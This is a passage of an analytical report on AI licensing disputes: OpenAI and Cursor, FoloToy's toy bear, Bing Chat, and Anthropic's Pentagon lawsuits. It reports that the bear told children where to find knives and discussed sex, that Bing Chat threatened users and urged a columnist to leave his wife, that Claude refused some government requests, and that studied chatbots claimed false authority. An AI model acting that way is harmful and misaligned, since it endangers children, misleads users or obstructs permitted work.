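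OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause when SpaceX acquired Cursor. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), its custom contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November, the latest date it said the contract allowed, and to withhold future models, including GPT-6 Astra, in the meantime. That date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the clause may have set a 90-day limit. Without such a clause, a developer that cannot terminate without cause could end up supplying a rival that has bought its customer.

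OpenAI praised Cursor's team, with whom it had worked for nearly four years, and didn't accuse Cursor of breaking its terms. But it said it couldn't be confident that the new owner would comply, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) identifies xAI's violation as distillation.

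This is a hidden-type problem that arises after the contract begins. OpenAI had four years of evidence about Cursor's conduct, but much less about how Cursor would behave under SpaceX. Past breaches by the owner's other companies are a reasonable guide to that behavior, particularly when one of those companies trains a competing model and has admitted to learning from OpenAI's. But punishing Cursor for those breaches is awkward, because a team that had kept to the terms would lose access to the models and its users would have to change their habits.

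According to Engadget, the evidence about xAI came from Musk's cross-examination in the lawsuit he had brought against OpenAI. OpenAI didn't cite any evidence from its own monitoring. A developer that sells access to thousands of companies can hardly count on lawsuits like this one to reveal its competitors' breaches.

#### What Cursor stood to lose

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI served 5% of the tool's customers and that the two companies were talking. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reported that Cursor and its new owner had released Grok 4.5 together in July and offered it on every Cursor plan. In the compliance condition, V, the value of access over the next-best model, was low for Cursor because few of its customers chose OpenAI's models and it owned an alternative. OpenAI could therefore extract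 little by threatening to withdraw its models.

OpenAI's cutoff of Cursor would have been incomplete. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. OpenAI would have kept some of the revenue, but the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would collect the answers to train Grok, ending the contract with Cursor would have reduced that risk without removing it.

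Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, chose to keep supplying Cursor. Its co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor and was "excited for what comes next with them at SpaceX", as Engadget reported. Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had found it odd to sell to a code editor that a rival only planned to buy. By the time of Brown's statement, Anthropic was reportedly paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026). That arrangement may explain Anthropic's enthusiasm, though it might also have wanted the customers that OpenAI was about to stop serving.

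Cursor's users had the least say, because they weren't parties to the contract that set their two and a half months of notice. The Next Web notes that, since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. Nobody has ruled on whether access to a model through an API counts as a cloud service under those rules. Even if it does, the rules protect customers who choose to leave, and a provider that stops serving its customers owes them only what the contract promises.

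#### What happened on and after 12 November

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models without giving a new deadline, according to Clubic. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in it. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold.

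The companies have published little about what changed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections governing its models and their outputs, and that it had improved its own safeguards. OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams, which suggests that the protections include some technical control, perhaps on what SpaceX can store, as well as a promise, though outsiders can't check this. Grok Build said it was committed to offering a variety of outside models. Neither company disclosed the price.

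One reading is that the threat worked, because OpenAI used a clause that expired soon after a takeover to force a negotiation and got terms better suited to an owner it distrusted. OpenAI's public rules also changed between the extension and the deal, when the usage policy with the longer ban on training rival models took effect on 20 November.

Commercial motives may explain the reversal just as well. Clubic relays TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted revenue from a popular coding tool before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI as it did to Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed either suggestion. Both explanations could be true, because a developer that wants a customer has a strong reason to look for safeguards that would let it accept the deal. A weakness in this account is that OpenAI had given past breaches as the reason for distrust, and those breaches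 hadn't changed by December.

### FoloToy's talking bear, November 2025

The complaint against the toy maker FoloToy concerned harm to users. Its bear Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk with children. In November 2025 PIRG, a US consumer group, published tests in which Kumma said where to find knives, pills and matches and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual practices in detail. PIRG found that the toy's safeguards tended to weaken as a conversation went on, so a short check before release could easily have missed the worst answers.

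OpenAI told PIRG within days that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid uses that endanger or sexualise minors. The company took its toys off sale and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales before the end of the month, saying it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards. Futurism reported that the bear's settings now offered versions of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI had apparently restored access.

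PIRG discovered the fault by buying the toy and talking to it. If FoloToy used OpenAI's API directly, OpenAI had the text of the conversations and could have looked for a product that discussed sex while addressing a child. PIRG, unlike OpenAI, had the finished product, so it could see the age on the packaging, hear the bear's voice, and keep talking for as long as a bored child might. Such testing costs a small group the price of a toy and some staff time, but it reaches only products that the group thinks to buy.

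PIRG's later testing exposed a different weakness, the difficulty of tracing a toy to a developer's customer. In December 2025, PIRG reported that an AI bunny from a company called Alilo, which advertised that the toy used an OpenAI model, also discussed sexual topics. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from the company's domain, and was investigating. If Alilo's claim was true, it was probably buying access through an intermediary. If the claim was false, OpenAI was being blamed for another company's model. In either case, OpenAI had no obvious account to suspend, and PIRG knew about the toy before OpenAI did.

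Screening could have caught both companies earlier. A developer could require any customer whose product is for children to apply for approval and submit the product for testing, much as security firms must apply for looser safeguards. But security firms apply to get access the public doesn't have, while a toy maker that discloses its product is for children gets only extra scrutiny. Careless toy makers therefore have a reason not to disclose it.

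### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. According to a Wall Street Journal report that June, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that rushing the release without more training risked inaccurate and bizarre answers, but Microsoft went ahead. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It also told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

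The Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI may have welcomed the story once the product had embarrassed Microsoft. But later reporting also suggests that Microsoft didn't always wait for agreement. The two companies had a joint safety board meant to approve major releases. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

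OpenAI had little leverage over Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest billions of dollars more in the company, supplied nearly all its computing power, and ran OpenAI's models on its own servers. In the developer's condition for cutting off a customer, q × H > R, Microsoft's value as a customer (R) was close to the value of OpenAI. A cut-off would not have been justified even if exposure had been certain, and OpenAI could do little more than issue a warning. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over use limits also involved a powerful customer.

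### Who noticed, and what they did about it

The table sorts the cases by what triggered them. "Ownership" means the developer objected to the deployer's current or prospective owner, and "competition" means it objected to a rival's use of the model.

| Case | Trigger | Who noticed | Basis | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of Claude (2025) | Competition | Developer | Ban on building competing products | Unknown | Access withdrawn, except for benchmarking and safety evaluations |
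| xAI's use of Claude (2026) | Competition | Developer, presumably | Probably the same ban | Unknown | Staff lost Claude in Cursor |
| Windsurf (2025) | Ownership | Press reports of the planned purchase | None named | Under a week's notice | Direct access back after about six weeks, under a different buyer |
| Cursor (2026) | Ownership | Public announcement of the purchase | Change-of-control clause | Notice 14 days after closing, with a shut-off planned on day 90 | No cut-off; new agreement |
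| FoloToy (2025) | Safety | Campaign group | Rules protecting minors | Suspended within days of the report | Access apparently restored the same month |
| Bing Chat (2023) | Safety | Developer before launch, users and press afterwards | None known | No enforcement | Microsoft launched, then limited the product itself |

These cases don't show that developers enforce their terms faster to protect sales than to protect people, as critics of AI companies often suspect. The quickest documented response followed a safety complaint, when OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. Cursor had two and a half months to prepare for a cut-off that never happened. The time between discovery and action in the two competition cases is unknown, so their speed can't be compared with the others.

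OpenAI acted quickly once PIRG had published its report, but Kumma was already on sale, and a child could have had the same conversations in the weeks before. The response would look slower if measured from the first harmful answer, though nobody outside FoloToy and OpenAI can work out by how much. The ownership cases have no comparable delay, because the developer can learn of a takeover from the newspapers without monitoring the deployer.

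Punishments for competition also seem to have lasted longer than those for safety violations. FoloToy apparently regained access to OpenAI's models within weeks, after auditing itself, while OpenAI regained access to Anthropic's models only for particular purposes. The difference may partly reflect leniency on safety, but a toy maker can change its filters or switch to a newer model, whereas OpenAI can't stop being Anthropic's competitor. It would be fairer to compare how thoroughly each developer checked before restoring access, but OpenAI hasn't described what it checked at FoloToy.

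Customer size and publicity explain these outcomes at least as well as what triggered each dispute. FoloToy was small, the complaint involved children, and PIRG had already tied the answers to OpenAI's model. With a low-value customer and an effectively 100% chance of exposure, the developer's condition for a cut-off was easily met. Microsoft was too valuable to punish, and Cursor, which lay in between, ended with a negotiated deal. A small company that breached a competition clause might lose access as fast as FoloToy did, and a large one that endangered its users might get a warning and time to fix the fault.

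### Cases that nobody hears about

Only public cases can be counted, and they aren't a fair sample. Windsurf and Cursor have many users who would notice within hours if a model disappeared from the menu. But when a developer closes the account of a small company whose tool writes scam messages, neither side has much reason to announce it. Anthropic's threat reports describe some safety cases, such as the dating-app studio, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

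The public record could be misleading about why developers suspend deployers. Suppose developers suspended 1,000 small businesses in a year for safety reasons and ten well-known companies for commercial reasons. If the press reported one in 500 of the small-business suspensions and half of the others, readers would see two safety suspensions and five commercial ones, although 99% of all suspensions were for safety.

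A developer may also knowingly let a major customer ignore a safety rule to keep the account, and such a decision leaves no public record unless someone discloses it. The Bing Chat case became known only because people talked to reporters. A rival cut off for commercial reasons has an incentive to publicise it, as Windsurf did the same week, but a customer whose breach the developer has tolerated will not complain, and the people it harms may not know which model was involved.

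## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use limits

In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every limit on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic kept two limits, and the Pentagon shut it out of defence work. The Pentagon made its demand openly, whereas other customers might quietly break the rules, and the lawsuits that followed made private emails and contract terms public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

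### How Claude reached the military

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through an intermediary, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic could see almost nothing the military did with the model. It supplied the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and the Pentagon and cloud companies tested it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see those either.

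Anthropic's limits depended on a usage policy that its partners had accepted. This policy was looser than the commercial one and let the military use Anthropic's models to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

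The Pentagon knew about these limits when it bought Claude. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause that would allow it, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording.

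On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, a deal on Anthropic's terms would have needed an exception to the rule, and other vendors could have asked for the same.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that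 it is indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

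Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

### The argument against a supplier's veto

Voters who dislike how the military uses force can remove the president and members of Congress, but not Anthropic's executives. A company that can forbid an operation the law permits has taken a decision away from people who answer to the public. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the later appeals court ruling for the Pentagon, held that balancing the competing risks is a job for the president and the secretary of war (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

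The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds that terms like "mass surveillance" have unclear boundaries, and that a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to interpret them. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but it would have given the company a say in live operations.

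An incident in 2026 seemed to confirm the worry. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the military. Michael complained that Anthropic's existing terms with the main contractor clearly allowed that use. It is unclear from the record whether the executive had moral doubts or doubted that Claude could do the job. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Because Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, conversations like this were among its few ways to learn what the military was doing. Michael then cited the conversation as a reason to distrust the company.

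Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to the military's work while reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

This argument is strongest if the Pentagon has no good alternative, but Hegseth said it had many. A "lawful" use standard is also a weaker safeguard in classified work, where the Pentagon's lawyers usually decide what the law allows and few outsiders can check.

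### The argument for refusing

Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons mostly because it believed Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them, given the consequences of a mistake. Withholding approval for that reason is a judgment about the product and doesn't tell the military how to operate. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so it could judge Claude's reliability for itself, but Anthropic had trained Claude and knew more about how it failed. The objection could no longer apply as models improve.

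Anthropic justified the exclusion for surveillance by arguing that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold location records, social media posts and property records on millions of people but lack the staff to combine them. A model could combine them into a profile of each person. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

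The democratic objection has more force here, because an AI company has no special authority to say what surveillance law should be. But if Anthropic declines to sell its model for surveillance, Congress could still authorise the surveillance, and the Pentagon could buy another model for it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against using Anthropic.

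Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its deeply held values, so reliability was not its only reason for refusing, and better models alone might not have ended the dispute. It still had the right to refuse, since a supplier may decline business on moral grounds.

Both sides could have kept their positions if the Pentagon had let the contract lapse and bought from another company. Lin stressed that it was free to do this. The lawsuits were about the punishment the Pentagon added.

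### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. Two of its three published limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, cover the same subjects as Anthropic's.

The summaries of OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits differ slightly in wording. "Mass surveillance of Americans" would cover an American student in Paris but perhaps not a French tourist in New York, while "domestic" surveillance suggests that the tourist is covered and the student is not. A ban on "directing" autonomous weapons may also be narrower than a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's wording might allow a model to rank targets for a drone steered by other software, while Anthropic's might forbid it. Definitions in the full contracts could settle such cases.

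A more important difference is whether the limits go beyond the law. If the Pentagon followed Hegseth's January memorandum when it contracted with OpenAI, OpenAI's limits can't forbid anything the law allows, and they may loosen if the law changes. If it didn't, it gave OpenAI an exception it refused to Anthropic. The first possibility seems more likely, because Hegseth had insisted three days earlier that no vendor would have a veto.

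Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. The court record does support OpenAI's criticism of relying on usage policies for classified work, because it shows that Anthropic couldn't have detected a breach of its own two limits.

Not all OpenAI and Google employees took their employers' side. Some filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

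### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used both Section 3252, a military procurement law, and Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Challenges to a FASCSA designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
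|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose one? | No | Yes, because it trained restrictions into Claude |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was a hearing needed first? | Yes | No, a later chance to respond was enough |
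| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

#### What counts as manipulation

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do this. Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the designation, had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed that it could do neither, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

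In the D.C. Circuit the government also gave up the claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But FASCSA's definition is broader, ending with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of "or otherwise subvert". Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, the National Law Review explains. Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet the definition. The majority also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests.

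Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions in FASCSA's list. Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list based on the specific ones before it. However, the list also includes "extract data" with no mention of malice, which weakens her reading. The majority's reading has a bigger problem, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and so every frontier model would carry a supply-chain risk.

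FASCSA also requires the Pentagon to find that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted both findings, reasoning that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely and didn't have to review its uses system by system. If courts defer this much, these conditions will restrain the Pentagon very little.

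The ruling also blurs the difference between two kinds of restriction. Anthropic's two exclusions were contract terms that it couldn't enforce technically, whereas the refusals were behaviour it had trained into the model. One known case of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

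#### Was it retaliation?

The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, a separate question from the wording of the statutes. Once Anthropic had shown that its public speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's rhetoric in his announcement, and Michael cited the company's hostility in the press in his memo as one reason the risk had grown.

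The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisals, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin had also considered those negotiations, but concluded that the government was pursuing a deal in private while punishing Anthropic in public.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the appeals court's view, because he tied the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin's. The courts may have disagreed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin was also reviewing the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott, which reached companies whose work had nothing to do with the military. A contract dispute explains Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems much better than it explains a ban on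 selling to those companies.

The courts also differed on whether the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic first. Lin thought a hearing mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company had remote access to Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but called the error harmless. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court cited the urgency of the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic's later response hadn't changed the Pentagon's mind.

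### Where the case stands

Neither ruling cancels the other. The California judgment permanently blocks the Section 3252 designation and related actions by other agencies. The FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its Anthropic-related activities.

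On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its main complaint was that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

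On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that could apply to any software supplier. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But rehearings are rare, and three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

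The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the California court said Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two exclusions. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial policy, which forbids weapons development and would bind a defence contractor that bought Claude directly.

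### A customer that can punish its supplier

Anthropic's limits lasted for about two years because the Pentagon accepted them, and Lin's account includes no breach of either limit. Once the Pentagon withdrew its consent, Anthropic could do little except refuse to sign. By refusing, Anthropic avoided agreeing to uses it opposed, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model.

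In most licensing disputes, the developer can threaten the deployer with the loss of the model. In this one, the Pentagon could do far more damage to Anthropic than ending their contract would. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic feared that the full set of measures against it would cost several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

Suppose a developer would give up as much as $500 million to keep a limit it believes in. It would refuse a customer's terms if that meant losing only a $100 million contract, but it would give in if the customer could also frighten away $2 billion of other business. Anthropic held out despite the risk to its other business, which suggests that it put a very high value on the limits or expected the courts to help.

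Some of the damage was outside defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures. One partner switched from Claude to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The FASCSA designation also passes down the supply chain, much like a flow-down clause, except that the customer imposes the restriction. The Pentagon contractually requires suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work and asks some to certify that they have. According to the National Law Review, contractors can't be sure whether the ban covers a personnel or accounting system that indirectly supports a military contract. Some may therefore drop Claude entirely.

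Other developers now have a reason to offer the Pentagon looser terms, although there is little evidence that they have done so. OpenAI still published limits after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Other negotiations are private, and a developer that dropped a restriction to avoid a dispute would have no reason to announce it.

Few deployers have the Pentagon's power. A bank that dislikes a usage policy can complain or switch supplier, but it can't order thousands of other companies to stop using the model. The Pentagon also asked for permission, whereas developers elsewhere worry about hidden misuse, such as fraud by scammers. The case is therefore a better guide to what happens when governments and other dominant customers reject a limit than to whether ordinary deployers obey one.

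Anthropic was better able to resist than most developers. It could afford lawsuits in two courts, and it won a temporary injunction 17 days after filing in California. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, so that designation stayed in force throughout. A small developer that depended on government work might have had to accept "any lawful use" before a judge ruled.

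## Whether reputation disciplines developers and deployers

Anthropic lost Pentagon work over its refusal, but it also won public admiration. Public opinion can make a company police misuse only if people learn of the misuse, blame the right firm and take their business elsewhere.

### How a good name can enforce a promise

The standard account is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller promises high quality that buyers can't check before they pay, and no court enforces the promise. The seller could save money by delivering something worse, but its buyers would then find out and never return. It keeps its promise if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-off saving. Let π be its yearly profit, r the rate at which it discounts future money, and g the saving. The lost profit is worth π/r today, so the seller stays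 honest if

π / r ≥ g

An app company that earns $20,000 a year and discounts at 10% has future earnings worth $200,000 today. It would turn down a $50,000 saving from leaving out a message filter. If it doubts that it will survive and discounts at 50%, its future earnings are worth $40,000, so it would take the saving.

A seller that only covers its costs loses nothing if customers leave over poor quality, so Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay a premium for reliable quality. Competing firms then spend much of that premium on things like logos and advertising, which become worthless if the firm's name does. A frontier developer has far more invested in its name than a company that relabels another firm's chatbot.

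Reputation works much like the compliance condition, except that customers do the punishing. In Klein and Leffler's model, all customers hear about the cheating and know who did it. When a developer's model runs unnamed inside other firms' products, customers may not know whose model was misused. If the developer has $20 million at stake and a 1% chance that anyone traces a misuse to its model, preventing the misuse is worth at most $200,000 to it.

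The reputation model also depends on the buyer being the person harmed. The victims of a fake bank alert aren't the developer's customers, so the developer loses business only if its customers care about harm to strangers or dislike being associated with the scam.

Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) considers groups in which outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly, and so judge the member partly by the group's conduct. Some of the harm from a member's bad behavior falls on the others, so each member takes too little care. A group's bad reputation can also persist after the members who caused it have left, because newcomers who expect distrust whatever they do have less reason to behave well.

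Suppose ten developers of equal size supply unnamed chatbots, and a fraud scandal makes customers avoid all the chatbots, costing the developers $10 million in total. A $2 million safeguard would have prevented the scandal, but the developer responsible bears only $1 million of the loss, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

Deployers that advertise which model they use also form a group that shares the developer's reputation. A toy maker that prints the name of OpenAI's model on the box gains some of OpenAI's reputation and puts it at risk. OpenAI can at least suspend a deployer it knows about, as it did with FoloToy.

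### Whom people blame

In YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors*, a survey of more than 18,000 people in 17 markets, 54% put most of the blame for false information on the company using the chatbot, 26% on the chatbot's developer and 3% on the customers. This partly supports the assumption in Tsoy's basic model that only downstream firms lose reputation when something goes wrong. But YouGov told respondents that a separate developer existed, which a travel agency's customers, for example, may not know.

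Outsource Accelerator's *Healthcare consumers blame brands when AI gets it wrong, not the AI* (2026) reports on a smaller survey, in which 155 US healthcare consumers blamed the brand over the AI vendor by more than 2.6 to 1. That is close to YouGov's ratio of about 2 to 1. The sample is small, and Invoca, which ran the survey, sells software to such brands. Blaming a company is easier than leaving it, and neither survey shows how many people would leave.

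People blame developers when they know what the developer did. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, recruited 160 people in the UK and US to read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat competitors despite learning from its own tests that it could attack banks. In the other, the user asks only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests.

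In the first version, participants rated the developer's causal role about as highly as the malicious user's, though they blamed the user more. They also thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. Participants saw the user as less responsible than in an earlier experiment that left the developer out, especially in the second version, but their view of the AI barely changed. The story stated the developer's negligence as a fact, whereas the victim of a real fraud seldom sees a company's test results. It also had no deployer, so the experiment can't show how people would divide blame between a developer and a deployer.

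Some people blame the model itself when a chatbot behaves manipulatively. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a small study of such behaviour, when a chatbot claimed authority it didn't have, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot hid its reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

Blaming the software can shift the cost to victims. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% gave the AI some of it. After being told that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they divided it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on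 the calculation. A deployer therefore doesn't automatically inherit the blame that people put on its chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues left out the developer, reasoning that developers and deployers are usually both companies and can divide the liability by contract. That reasoning fits Microsoft and OpenAI better than a small app company, which accepts the developer's standard terms and the indemnity in them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had participants rank the user, the AI system and "the AI system's developer or deployer", which combined the two firms into one option.

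Courts may distinguish between developers and deployers more carefully than the public does. Nguyen and colleagues point to a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions that violate the state's discrimination rules. The law divides fault between the two according to how much each contributed, and applying it would require evidence about the developer's conduct that customers rarely see.

### What share prices show

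Researchers use event studies to estimate how much an incident costs a listed company. They predict how its share price would have moved without the news, usually from the wider market's movement. The abnormal return is the actual change minus the predicted one. If a share falls 4% on a day when they predicted a 1% rise, the abnormal return is −5%.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and recent ones did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors therefore seem to have reacted most to faults that a company's own customers would notice.

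Smaller firms' shares also fell by a larger percentage, but this is weak evidence that reputation restrains small deployers more. A $10 million loss is 10% of a company worth $100 million and 0.01% of one worth $100 billion. Even the small firms in the sample were publicly traded, and the app company with the scamming subscriber isn't.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% at US banks and financial firms that had AI incidents. The sample was only five firms, so one firm's loss could account for most of that average. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If those figures are right, investors mostly punished the firms involved, with little of the shared blame that Tirole describes.

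The method has problems even with larger samples. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that AI news can move competitors' shares too. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's share price, it also raises an industry index that includes AMD, so comparing Intel with that index exaggerates Intel's loss. Researchers have studied cyberattacks for much longer and still disagree about whether the average loss remains significant after correcting for statistical biases.

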